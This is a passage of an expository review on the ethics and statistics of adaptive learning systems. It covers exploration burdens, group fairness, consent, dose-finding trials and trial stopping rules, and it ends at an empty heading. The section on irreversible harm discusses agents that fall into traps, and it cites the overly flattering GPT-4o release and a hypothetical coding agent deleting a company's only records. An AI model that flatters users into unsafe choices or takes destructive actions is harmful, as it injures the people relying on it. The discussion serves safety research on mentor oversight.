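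*Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes that hospitals and regulators track CVaR and calibration error alongside regret for clinical AI that keeps learning. Calibration error is the gap between the risk a model predicts and how often the event happens. Chakraborty argues that clinical harm is concentrated in rare failures. For example, a model that predicts deaths in intensive care may be accurate on average but badly wrong about patients with unusual illnesses, and doctors may then make the wrong decisions about their care.

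Chakraborty applies CVaR to the worst 5% of prediction failures within one deployment, while in the table it covers the worst 5% of runs. A hospital can estimate Chakraborty's version from its own records, but only with a graded measure of harm. If every result is either a success or a failure, the worst 5% of results are all failures whether patients get A or B, so the measure is the same for both. The estimate also relies on only 50 of every 1,000 patients.

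The evidence for the proposal is one simulated example, which Chakraborty calls a toy. Over 12 months, the model's ability to rank patients by risk hardly changes, while its calibration error rises from 0.02 to 0.12 and its CVaR from 0.08 to 0.28. Both exceed preset safety limits by month 6. The example gives no clinical unit for the CVaR figures, so a reader can't tell how much harm 0.28 represents. Calibration error alone would have revealed the problem. The proposal is still sensible, but a regulator would need results from real hospitals before setting a limit. For a learning system, the regulator should also ask for the CVaR over simulated runs before release, because the hospital's records will cover only one run.

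### Why early users pay for later ones

A system explores only because later people can benefit from what it learns. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current user, who would prefer the option that looks best now. In the test with 100 people per option, the first 200 people lose 5 successes per 100, while the other 800 lose less than 1 per 100.

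Some systems can avoid most of this burden. A greedy algorithm always uses the option that looks best for the current person. It does badly with A and B after an unlucky start, but Raghavan and colleagues proved that it can nearly match the lowest possible average regret if the choices it faces vary enough from one user to the next and outcomes depend linearly on their features. Different options then look best for different users, so the system gets varied data without deliberately giving anyone an option that looks worse. An approver should ask whether the operator has checked for these conditions before accepting that some users must be given worse-looking options so the system can learn.

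### When one group does the exploring

Minimising total regret can put nearly all the exploration on one group. Baek and Farias (2021) show this in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* with an example that we can restate as two clinics. Both can use a new treatment, and each also has an established treatment that the other lacks. The new treatment turns out to be slightly worse than the north clinic's established treatment and much worse than the south clinic's. A patient in the north therefore loses less by trying it, so the policy with the lowest total regret does almost all the testing there. The south clinic benefits from the results with almost no testing of its own, although its patients already have the better established treatment.

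In a simulation with 3,000 people, the south group almost never got the inferior shared option after the first 200. A policy that divided exploration more evenly had only 4.7% more total regret. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) studies the same problem from the side of those who benefit. It proves that, under certain conditions, someone who can use other people's results can keep their total regret below a fixed limit, however long the process lasts.

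Baek and Farias also applied their method to warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can differ tenfold between patients. They used records of 5,700 patients to model a system that learns whether each person needs a low, medium or high dose. The table shows the long-run regret of three race groups, which the study identifies only by letters. Regret is given as a multiple of the logarithm of the number of patients.

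| Group | Learning alone | Lowest total regret | Bargained split |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Second | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| Third | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| All patients | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |

The bargained split maximises the sum of the logarithms of the groups' gains, where a group's gain is the regret it avoids by sharing data instead of learning alone. A given percentage change in gain therefore counts equally for every group. Compared with the policy that minimises total regret, this split raises the third group's gain from 7.6 to 24.6 and reduces the total gain by only 0.8%. The second group loses over a quarter of its gain.

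The third group still bears about two-thirds of the regret under the bargained split, and the first group bears none. Baek and Farias call the result fair because of how it divides the gains, but someone who thinks groups should share the burden equally could reasonably disagree. The figures are also totals for groups of different sizes, so they do not show what a typical patient in each group loses.

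Raghavan and colleagues found that a group can even do worse because other people use the same system. In their example, 95% of drivers can cross a river only by the top bridge. Most of the minority can use only the bottom bridge, and a few can use either. The system quickly learns about the top bridge from the majority, so it sends minority drivers who have a choice to the bottom bridge to learn about that one. If the top bridge is better, those drivers lose more than they would if the system served only the minority. If the bottom bridge is better, the majority's presence helps them. No algorithm can do as well in both cases as the better of the two arrangements, serving the minority alone or serving both groups.

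The loss in this example is tiny, however. With a million drivers, the bridges differ by 0.1 percentage points and about 2,500 drivers have a choice, so the minority loses at most 2.5 good trips. Baek and Farias call the example "somewhat pathological" because the gap between the bridges shrinks as the number of drivers grows. They find that when the gap is fixed, another group's presence does no harm in the long run. The uneven split of exploration is a more serious problem because it persists even with fixed gaps.

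### A good average can hide a harmed group

Some groups keep getting an option that is worse for them after exploration ends. Suppose option A succeeds for 70% of the majority but only 20% of a minority that makes up a fifth of the population, while option B succeeds for 50% of both groups. A's average success rate is 60%, so a system that always gives A has zero regret against the best single option. But in every 1,000 people, the 200 in the minority have 60 fewer successes than they would with B.

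Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi (2025) warn in *Beyond ATE* that minimising regret too aggressively may leave too little exploration to discover such differences. Detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 50% with 80% power takes about 40 minority members on each option. A test of 100 people per option would include only about 20 of them on each. After that test, a low-regret rule that ignored group membership would stop giving B to anyone.

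Li and colleagues also argue that the best trade-offs between regret and accuracy naturally promote fairness between groups. This is consistent with Baek and Farias, who warn about policies that minimise regret alone, because Li and colleagues also require accurate estimates for every type of person. To get the benefit, the operator has to record the characteristics that matter. A reviewer should ask for results by group and the number of people behind each result, since a group with ten members on B may appear to do well by chance.

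### Which unequal losses are acceptable?

Suppose usual care succeeds for 58% of people. In the test with 100 people per option, the first 200 people have a 55% chance of success, so they can expect 6 fewer successes than with usual care. The other 800 have a 59.2% chance, so they can expect about 10 more. People who agree on these numbers may still disagree about whether to run the test.

Someone who adds up gains and losses would run it, because it produces about four more successes. Regret adds them up in the same way. In *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022) object that total welfare can be high even when a system tests drugs carelessly on its first patients. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) has a starker example with two people, in which a policy gives almost everything to the one who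 benefits slightly more and still has near-optimal regret. Simple regret does not solve the problem because, as Barman and colleagues point out, it resembles a concern for the worst off only if one leaves out the initial test subjects.

Another view gives priority to the people who do worst. Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2025), in *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits*, use a formula that can express different degrees of priority:

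regret of order p = μ* − [(1/n) × Σ E[μ(t)]^p]^(1/p), summed over t = 1, 2, …, n

Here μ* is the best option's success rate and E[μ(t)] is person t's chance of success before the system assigns an option. With p = 1, this is ordinary regret per person. Lower values of p give more weight to people with poor chances. As p approaches zero, the mean in the formula becomes the geometric mean, which gives what Barman and colleagues call Nash regret. As p approaches negative infinity, only the worst-off person counts.

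In the test of A and B, ordinary regret is 16.2 successes per 1,000 people, Nash regret is 16.4, and the figure for the worst-off person is 50. Ordinary and Nash regret are close because the first 200 people have a 55% chance of success and the rest have a 59% chance. If B never worked, the first 200 would have a 30% chance, ordinary regret would be 60, and Nash regret would be 78.

Counting only the worst-off person is too crude to guide a design. Sarkar and colleagues observe that no system can eliminate the loss of the first person, who has to go before there are any data. The test and a permanent equal split both give the worst-off person a 55% chance, so a designer who considered only that person would be indifferent between them, even though the test loses 16 successes and the equal split loses 50. Giving moderate priority to people with poor chances avoids this problem, but the designer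 then has to choose p and defend the choice.

A third approach is to consider whether each person could reasonably accept the risk beforehand. In the example, each early person gives up 3 percentage points and each later person gains 1.2, so no later person has as much at stake as an early one. If we strictly compare individuals, the early people could reject the test even if a million people came later and gained over 12,000 successes between them, which many would find unreasonable. Defenders of this approach can answer that the early people may volunteer, and that a small risk is easier to accept than a large one even when the totals are the same. But if the operator never asks them, their willingness to volunteer can't justify the test.

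### Equal chances and unequal results

A random draw can give people equal chances but unequal outcomes. Suppose that one option always works, another never does, and exactly one of 1,000 people will get the useless one. If the system always gives it to the first arrival, ordinary regret is 0.001 per person, but Nash regret is 1, the highest possible value, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. If the system instead tosses a coin to choose between the first two arrivals, one person still gets the useless option and ordinary regret stays the same, but Nash regret falls to 0.0014.

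The coin toss makes the process fairer because it doesn't single out either person in advance. Sarkar and colleagues' algorithm likewise gives the options in a random order during its first phase. But the person who loses the toss gets nothing for having had a fair chance, so the operator may still owe them follow-up care or an early switch to the better option.

Judging a system by which option each person received is more workable than aiming for equal results, since the system can control the option but not luck. Barman and colleagues considered applying the geometric mean to what actually happens to each person but rejected the idea, because one failed treatment would reduce the mean to zero even if everyone got the best option.

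Each person's chance of getting the worse option also does not show whether people get it together. In the test of A and B, each of the last 800 people has a 7.7% chance of getting B. That could mean that about 62 of them get B in every run, or that all 800 get it in 7.7% of runs, as happens in this design. Ordinary and Nash regret are the same in both cases. This design treats the 800 people alike in any one run, but its worst runs are much worse than those of a design that always gives B to about 62 people. A reviewer who cares about both equal treatment and avoiding disasters has to decide which matters more, and should ask for the distribution of losses over runs as well as each person's chances.

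### Consent to being learned from

Trial participants normally agree to take part after hearing about the risks, and an independent ethics committee reviews the plan beforehand. These protections sometimes fall short, as when the doctors in the Harvard ECMO trial did not tell some parents about the new treatment. Users of a product that learns from them often have no such protections and may not know that the system is experimenting on them.

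Raghavan and colleagues based their bridge example on concerns that Bird, Barocas and colleagues raised in *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016). That paper argues that systems that run experiments by themselves create risks beyond those of the company experiments that had already caused controversy, especially in services such as transport and healthcare. Such a system is harder for an ethics committee to review than a trial comparing two named treatments, because the system keeps choosing whom to experiment on and no researcher writes a plan for each comparison.

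Raghavan and colleagues also note that a system that only recommends products has to give users, who make their own choices, a reason to try something that looks worse for them. A system that assigns options directly avoids this difficulty only because its users cannot refuse.

An operator should ask users separately for consent to learn from their reactions and for consent to explore. A person may be willing to let a system learn from their reactions but unwilling to get a weaker option for the sake of later users. Another may accept some exploration but not want the company to keep their data. People who refuse exploration will still benefit from what the system learns from others. If half of all users refuse, the test of A and B still needs 200 people, but finding them takes twice as long, and they may not be typical of everyone else. Sim's concern that adaptive assignment encourages patients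 to think a trial is choosing for their benefit also applies to how an operator explains exploration to users.

A system that learns from people can harm them even if it always gives them the best option. Li and colleagues note that summary statistics from genetic studies can reveal who took part, and that browsing records can sometimes be linked to the people behind them. One safeguard is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single person's data can change the results much. Li and colleagues prove that their version adds only a negligible amount to regret and estimation error when the number of people is large. A small hospital could lose more accuracy, and it would still need people's permission to use their data.

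### Public objections to experiments

People may object to an experiment even when they accept everything it compares. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow safety precautions and could either print them on the doctors' badges or put up posters. Participants often rated a randomised comparison as less appropriate than adopting either policy for everyone without testing it. The pattern appeared in nine areas, including healthcare and the design of self-driving vehicles, and was just as strong among people with more education.

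Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn challenged this conclusion in *Critical Condition* (2020). In six studies of company experiments, participants did not rate an experiment as less acceptable than the worst policy in it. If they accepted all the policies, they also accepted the experiment. This suggests that people object to bad policies, not to experimenting. Amazon's 2000 pricing experiment fits this explanation fairly well. Li and colleagues recount that customers were furious to learn that the company had randomly charged them different prices for the same DVDs. Many people would dislike unequal prices even without an experiment.

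Heck, Chabris and colleagues replied in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare* (2020). They asked 1,955 people to judge both the policies and the experiment, which let the researchers compare each person's answers. Many disapproved of an experiment even though they approved of the policies it compared. The objection therefore seems real, but its strength depends on the scenario. All of these studies asked people to judge descriptions, so they don't show how many would refuse to take part if someone explained the risks and asked them.

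An operator who avoids the objection by giving everyone an untested option may do more harm. If a hospital picks A or B by guesswork for all 1,000 patients, it loses 50 successes on average, the same as an equal split. Half the time it loses 100, and either way it learns nothing about the option it rejected. Testing each option on 100 people reduces the average loss to 16. That is a good reason to run the test, and the hospital can share that reason with patients when it asks for their consent.

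## Preventing harm that cannot be undone

So far, every loss has been limited. When option B fails, regret rises by a fixed amount and the system goes on to serve the next person. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all learning theory assumes, explicitly or not, that no single mistake does too much harm. Under that assumption, a system can try everything, because later successes can outweigh any early loss. The assumption fails for a surgical robot that kills a patient, or a coding agent that deletes a company's only copy of its records. A conservative bandit's safety budget doesn't help here, because it allows later losses if earlier successes offset them.

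### Traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example. A system earns one point per step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it enters a trap, a state where it can never earn another point. A second environment could be identical except that a and b are swapped.

At the first step the system has no data, so it takes action a with the same probability p in both environments. Over n steps, its expected regret is about (1 − p) × n in the first environment and p × n in the second. One of these must be at least n/2, so no rule that learns only by trial can guarantee sublinear regret in both. With treatments A and B, a failed try means one lost success and leaves the system better informed. In these two environments, the system learns from a wrong try exactly which action was right, but it can no longer use the information.

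Some learning guarantees, like deviation regret, hide irreversible harm because they measure a system's performance only from the position it has reached. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies systems that are certain to become optimal eventually in any environment a computer could simulate. Such a system has to keep trying every course of action, because an untried one might be better. The paper proves that, unless the environment offers nearly maximal reward forever, the system ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it can no longer cause its own destruction. It still counts as optimal, because even the best policy would do just as badly from that position.

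Ordinary low-regret rules also do this, to a lesser degree. With A and B, even a rule with the lowest long-run regret gives B to about 680 of the first million people. If each use of B also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the service permanently, the service would have only about a 51% chance of surviving all 680.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell let the system ask a mentor for help, such as a doctor who supervises a medical AI. At each step, the system sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ(t) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through all n steps is therefore a product:

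μ(1) × μ(2) × … × μ(n)

A nearly perfect payoff of 0.999 at each step leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. To have a 99% chance of surviving that long, the risk per step has to be about 1 in 100,000, and for a million steps it has to be about 1 in 100 million.

Regret is now the mentor's chance of survival minus the system's. If the mentor's payoff is 0.9999 per step, the mentor has a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, and a system with a payoff of 0.999 per step has a regret of about 0.54. The system never observes these payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

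Slowly growing regret is not good enough when harm cannot be undone. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the system's risks over n steps add up to ln n, the growth rate that counts as excellent in the A/B problem. The average risk per step tends to zero, but the chance of survival is at most 1/n, or one in 1,000 after 1,000 steps. Even if the risks never add up to more than 1, the chance of survival could be 37% or lower, so the total risk has to tend to zero, not just the average.

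The total risk is smaller when the planned number of steps is larger, because a system that will run for longer has to be more careful from the start. Within a single run, the total still cannot shrink as time passes, since it is a sum of risks.

### When asking for help is enough

A system that asked at every step would be as safe as its mentor, but it would save the mentor no work. Plaut and colleagues therefore also require the share of steps on which the system asks to tend to zero. They prove that, in general, no algorithm can meet both requirements. If that share tends to zero, the worst-case regret tends to 1, which means catastrophe is almost certain even with a perfectly safe mentor.

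The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. Each section has one safe action and one slightly dangerous one, and knowing which is safe in one section gives no clue about the others. Suppose there are 30,000 sections and the system asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It has to guess in at least 29,000 sections, and it is wrong about half the time. With a typical setting of the proof's constants, a wrong guess has an average risk of only 1 in 120,000. But the system makes about 483,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of survival falls below 2%.

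The system can avoid this result if it knows in advance that the mentor's policy belongs to a sufficiently simple class. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. For example, the class of policies of operating on a tumour only if it is larger than some threshold has a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold leads a doctor to operate on the smaller of two tumours and leave the larger. In the proof's example, the dimension grows with the number of sections.

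A finite VC dimension is enough if new situations do not cluster too heavily in any small region. If an opponent can choose each situation to mislead the system, the guarantee needs a stricter condition, a finite Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes such an opponent can force even the best learner to make.

### How the system decides to ask

The algorithm gives a weight to each policy that the mentor might be following. Occasionally, at random, it asks the mentor for help and lowers the weights of policies that don't match the answer. At each step, it draws a policy according to the weights and finds the action that policy would take. It then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If that situation is more than a set distance from the current one, the algorithm asks the mentor for help.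 Otherwise it takes the action.

This check depends on an assumption called local generalisation:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Here μ(x, y) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the system takes action y in situation x, m(x) is the mentor's action in x, and L is a constant. In other words, what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The weights limit how many mistakes the system makes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

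If a single number describes each situation and we ignore constants and logarithms, the guarantee allows about 100 mistakes over a million steps, each with a risk of 1 in 10,000, for a total risk of 1%. Over a billion steps, it allows 1,000 mistakes, but each has a risk of only 1 in a million, so the total falls to 0.1%. The system also asks less often, on about 3% of steps instead of 10%.

### Earning reward as well as surviving

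A system could avoid catastrophe and still be useless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) also requires the system to earn reward, in a world where its actions determine the situations it meets later. Like the policy regret of Arora and colleagues, the paper's measure compares whole paths from the same starting point. It compares the system's path with the mentor's, so if the system falls into a trap, its regret keeps growing.

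They prove that an algorithm of the same kind can keep both its regret and the number of questions it asks growing more slowly than the number of steps. It needs no resets and allows infinitely many possible states. Earlier guarantees, including Kosoy's, assumed a finite number of states.

The proof bounds the total risk of catastrophe, then shows that regret in reward is at most about n times that risk, where n is the number of steps, because one fatal mistake can lose all the remaining reward. When one number describes each situation, the bound on total risk over a million steps is about 3%, again ignoring constants and logarithms. So the system could lose up to about 32,000 of a possible million points, and it would ask about 32,000 questions.

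The number of questions grows as situations become more complicated. If ten numbers describe each situation, the same formula gives about 530,000 questions in a million steps, and a patient's medical record contains far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues say in the 2025 paper that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, but they suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

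### Are the assumptions realistic?

The mentor's safety limits the guarantee. If the mentor's payoff is 0.999 per step, a system that matches the mentor perfectly has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell write that if no available mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

The mentor also has to answer in time. In the model, nothing changes until the mentor answers. A surgeon standing beside a robot may have time to step in, but a backup driver with two seconds to react may not. Even when time is not critical, 32,000 questions at five minutes each would take one person more than a year of full-time work.

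A system without a mentor may still be able to do nothing. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a system that can either abstain, for a reward of zero, or act, for a reward of at most 1 and a possible loss of any size. Their system acts only in a trusted region around a situation where it knows that acting helps, and stops acting where results have shown harm. Its average regret tends to zero if the situations keep coming from the same distribution. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can achieve this, and the system should never act. The approach also requires abstaining to be safe, which it usually is for a system that suggests code edits, but not for a car in the fast lane or a system treating a heart attack.

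Similarity is harder to judge than the formula suggests. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm and the other 3.1 mm, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, size alone would be misleading, and the system would need a measure of similarity that put the two spots far apart. The system doesn't need the value of the constant L or have to build the measure itself, but it does need a perfectly reliable way to determine how far a new situation is from earlier ones. The 2025 paper compares this to perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs, which remains an open problem.

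Regret against a mentor also fails to reward a system for doing better than the mentor. If a doctor always gives B, a system that learns to do the same has no regret, even though A would succeed for 100 more people in every 1,000. Kosoy's more ambitious guarantee is that the system can approach the best policy if the advisor avoids traps and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. A doctor who chooses between A and B by tossing a coin would qualify if both are safe. But Kosoy also assumes that the system starts with a finite list of possible environments that includes the true one.

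### First doses in humans

In the first trials of a new drug, no one knows the safe dose. Investigators assume that a higher dose is at least as toxic as a lower one, so they work up from low doses. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* (Jaki, Clive and Weir, 2013) describes how cancer trials usually start well below the expected highest safe dose, then raise the dose in steps of 100%, 67%, 50%, 40% and finally 33%. A trial that started at 10 mg would move to 20, 33, 50, 70 and 93 mg. The aim is to find the highest dose with an acceptable risk of "dose-limiting toxicity", a serious side effect that disrupts normal activities and needs treatment.

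Most of these trials use the 3+3 rule. Three patients get the same dose, one at a time and at least a week apart. If none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three get a higher dose. If two or three have one, escalation stops. If one patient has one, three more get the same dose, and escalation continues only if none of those three has a dose-limiting toxicity.

*How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) describes a leukaemia trial with planned daily doses of 0.5, 1, 3, 5 and 6 mg per square metre of body surface. The first three patients got 0.5 mg, and none had a dose-limiting toxicity. The next three got 3 mg, and one of them had a dose-limiting toxicity. Under the 3+3 rule, three more patients would have received 3 mg. If the true risk at that dose were 33%, there would be a 30% chance that none of these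 three had a toxicity and the dose went up again.

The investigators instead used the continual reassessment method, which fits a curve for the risk at every dose. The curve uses all the results so far and the doctors' earlier estimates, which were 5%, 10%, 15%, 33% and 50%. The next patients get the dose whose estimated risk is closest to a target, which was 33% in this trial. With the trial's published settings, the estimated risks after the second group are about 20% at 3 mg and 39% at 5 mg. The second figure is closer to 33%, so the recommended dose was 5 mg, while the 3+3 rule would have kept it at 3 mg. Four of the 12 patients who received 5 mg had toxicities, and the investigators ultimately chose that dose.

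The two methods give different results because the 3+3 rule uses only data from the current dose, and one toxicity in three patients is little evidence. Jaki and colleagues calculate that it is compatible with a true risk anywhere from 0.8% to 90.6%. The model-based method gives a more precise estimate by relying on its curve and the earlier estimates, which may be wrong. After the first three patients in the leukaemia trial, its recommended next dose was 6 mg, twelve times what they had received. The investigators chose 3 mg instead. Designers can prevent such jumps by adding a rule against skipping untested doses.

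Raising doses more slowly does not guarantee that fewer patients receive too high a dose. Even when a dose would cause a toxicity in half of all patients, the 3+3 rule moves to a higher one about 17% of the time. *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* reports that an average of nine patients per trial received more than the maximum tolerated dose under the 3+3 rule, compared with four under a modified continual reassessment method. Only six trials used the modified method, and they may have differed from the 3+3 trials in other ways. The 3+3 rule remains popular, but *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, a review of trials from 2020 to 2022, found that its share of trials had fallen from 88% to 74%.

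### Warnings before a catastrophe

Dose-finding trials use information that is missing from the models of Plaut and colleagues. Many toxicities are serious but treatable, so they can warn investigators before a higher dose kills someone. The 2025 paper suggests that future systems could learn from similar warnings, as a person who gets serious food poisoning may become more careful about food.

Some catastrophes come without warning. In 2006, six healthy men in a British trial received TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. According to *Beyond Body Weight*, their dose was 500 times lower than one that had caused no harm in monkeys, but all six had life-threatening reactions. *Living in LALA land* adds that some suffered permanent injury. The monkey tests were misleading because the relevant immune cells differ between monkeys and humans. *Beyond Body Weight* also describes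 fialuridine, an antiviral drug that killed five people in a 1993 trial after tests in several species had shown no sign of the danger.

A longer wait between infusions could have protected most of the TGN1412 volunteers, who were harmed despite the low dose. The actual gap was about ten minutes. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that an expert group later advised giving the first dose of such a drug to one person, then waiting long enough for any reaction to develop. Waiting would not have helped the first volunteer, but the other five might never have received the drug.

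### Which harms from deployed AI are irreversible?

An operator can often reverse a change to a system without reversing its effects. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o within days of releasing an overly flattering one. If a user had died after stopping an essential medicine on the newer version's advice, the rollback would have come too late. Plaut and colleagues count medical errors, vehicle crashes and discriminatory sentencing among irreparable harms. Even if a court later overturns a prison sentence, the person has already lost the years they served.

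The product objective suits only some of these cases. It stops counting after the first catastrophe, which makes sense if that catastrophe ends the whole service or does society-wide damage. It makes little sense for a hospital system that serves a million people, of whom 1 in 10,000 would die even with the best care. The chance of no deaths is then practically zero for both the mentor and the system, so regret is practically zero even if the system causes ten times as many deaths.

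For such harms, the operator should add up the extra risks to individuals. Plaut and colleagues prove that their algorithms can also make this sum tend to zero, and the 2025 paper interprets the sum as the total irreversible damage. So an additive measure can still be right when harm is irreversible, provided the operator limits the total and not just the average.

An operator can separate the actions that people can undo from those they cannot. A coding agent can safely experiment with different ways to edit a file if an earlier version is easy to restore. It should not experiment with deleting data that has no backup, publishing a password or sending money. The operator can require human approval each time for such actions, or make them reversible, for instance by keeping deleted data for a month. The operator also has to consider how quickly people will notice a problem. A security hole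 is easy to repair on the day it appears, but once someone has used it to steal customers' records, repairing it does not undo the theft.

Operators can also release a new version to a few people first, as dose-finding trials do with new drugs. This works well for harms that are common and appear quickly. If nobody in a group of n people suffers a particular harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on its risk is still about 3/n. A trial in which none of 1,000 people is harmed is therefore compatible with a risk of 0.3%, or 3,000 people harmed among a million users. Operators also have to wait long enough for slow harms to appear before releasing the version to everyone.

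## Deciding when to stop

Releasing a new version to a few people first helps only if somebody knows when to extend it to everyone and when to withdraw it. A standard regret-minimising algorithm doesn't make either decision. If the new version is worse, the algorithm gives it to fewer and fewer people but never reports that it is worse, and if every version does harm, it keeps using the least harmful one. A clinical trial, by contrast, has to end, and its organisers normally write down beforehand which results would end it early.

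### Why repeated looks mislead

Robbins showed that unlimited looks at the data make a false positive certain, but even a few looks raise the risk. If options A and B are equally good, and the investigators run a test at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first positive result, the chance of a false positive is about 14%. This is lower than the 23% expected from five tests on separate groups of people, because each look includes all the earlier results. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* credits McPherson with explaining the problem to doctors in two simple tables.

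*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) simulates a trial of two treatments that both succeed 30% of the time. After 143 people had received each treatment, one led by 45 successes to 29 (p = 0.042). At the end, with about 355 people on each, the lead was still 16 successes, but the p-value had risen to 0.212. A team that stopped at the earlier point would have announced a benefit that did not exist.

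Trial organisers once commonly checked results repeatedly without a rule for when to stop. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) describes a survey of cancer trials. Most of them planned for a fixed number of patients, but the organisers analysed the results about every four to six months, usually without a stopping rule.

### Stopping boundaries

The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look, so that the chance of a false positive over the whole trial stays at 5%. Pocock's boundary uses the same threshold at every look, which for five looks is a p-value below about 0.016. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is very strict early on and ends close to the usual 5% level. The table shows both applied to a trial of A and B with up to 500 people on each option.

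| People on each option | Pocock: p-value below | Pocock: lead in successes | O'Brien–Fleming: p-value below | O'Brien–Fleming: lead in successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.016 | 17 | 0.000005 | 32 |
| 200 | 0.016 | 24 | 0.0013 | 32 |
| 300 | 0.016 | 29 | 0.008 | 32 |
| 400 | 0.016 | 34 | 0.023 | 32 |
| 500 | 0.016 | 38 | 0.041 | 32 |

The last column is constant because, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains, the O'Brien–Fleming test stops when the difference multiplied by the amount of information passes a fixed value. With equal groups, that amounts to a fixed lead in successes. Vogel's threshold rule, which did well on regret, also stops at a fixed lead, but of only 10. If A and B both succeeded half the time, Vogel's rule would still pick a winner in about 94% of runs of 1,000 people, even though its regret would be zero.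 The O'Brien–Fleming trial would announce a winner in only 5% of runs.

If A really succeeds for 60% of people and B for 50%, the O'Brien–Fleming trial stops after about 740 people on average and has a power of about 88%, almost as high as without the extra looks. If everyone who comes later gets A, regret falls from 50 to about 37. Pocock's boundary can end a trial much sooner, with a 16% chance of stopping after the first 200 people, compared with about 0.1% for O'Brien–Fleming. But a Pocock trial that runs to the end needs a larger lead to succeed, so its maximum size has to be larger for the same power. A third boundary, named after Richard Peto, requires a p-value below 0.001 at every interim look and below 0.05 at the last.

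These boundaries require a fixed number of looks, and the first two also require even spacing. Alpha spending removes both restrictions. The designer chooses a function that sets how much of the 5% the trial can use by the time a given fraction of the planned data is in. A designer might allow 1 percentage point by the halfway mark and the other 4 by the end. At each look, the statistician sets the threshold so that the total chance of a false positive so far matches the function's value. If the halfway look happens at 53% of the data instead, the statistician uses the value for 53%.

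Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial that used this method to test whether removing the clot mechanically helps stroke patients. The investigators planned to enroll 690 people. At the first interim analysis, when 174 had completed 90 days of follow-up, the p-value was 0.004, below the threshold of 0.0125, so they stopped enrolling. By then 221 people had joined, and including all of them hardly changed the estimated benefit.

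### Benefit, futility and harm

A trial can also stop for futility, when it is unlikely to show a benefit even if it continues. A futility rule cannot create a false positive, because a trial that stops this way claims no benefit, but it can miss a real benefit. SHINE, a trial of intensive blood sugar control after a stroke, stopped for futility at its fourth interim analysis, after enrolling 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients. A favourable outcome occurred in 20.5% of patients with intensive control and 21.6% with standard control.

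The choice of stopping boundary can decide whether a trial continues. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalysed a completed trial in myeloma, a blood cancer, as if it had used different stopping rules. The outcome was the hazard ratio, with values below 1 favouring the new treatment. With O'Brien–Fleming spending, the ratio at the second look was 0.87, just below the futility limit of 0.88, so the trial would have continued. Pocock spending required a larger trial and a stricter limit of 0.85. The ratio under that design was 0.88, so the trial would have stopped.

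The draft ICH guideline on adaptive trials calls for persuasive evidence before a trial stops for benefit, including enough patients and follow-up to judge safety. For futility, it recommends rules that the investigators may override. Some designs loosen the test for benefit on the assumption that a trial will always stop if it meets the futility rule. If the investigators continue such a trial anyway, the false positive rate exceeds its limit.

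Stopping a trial for harm is usually justified on weaker evidence than stopping it for benefit. If a trial wrongly concludes that a new drug works, doctors may give it to thousands of people. If the trial is stopped because the drug wrongly appears dangerous, patients outside the trial continue to get the care they would have had, although they may lose a useful treatment. The argument is weaker when the suspect drug is already in wide use, as in the CAST trial of heart drugs. Doctors had to be convinced before they would stop prescribing the drugs, so ending the trial at the first bad sign might have protected its participants but left many other patients taking them.

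### Who sees the results

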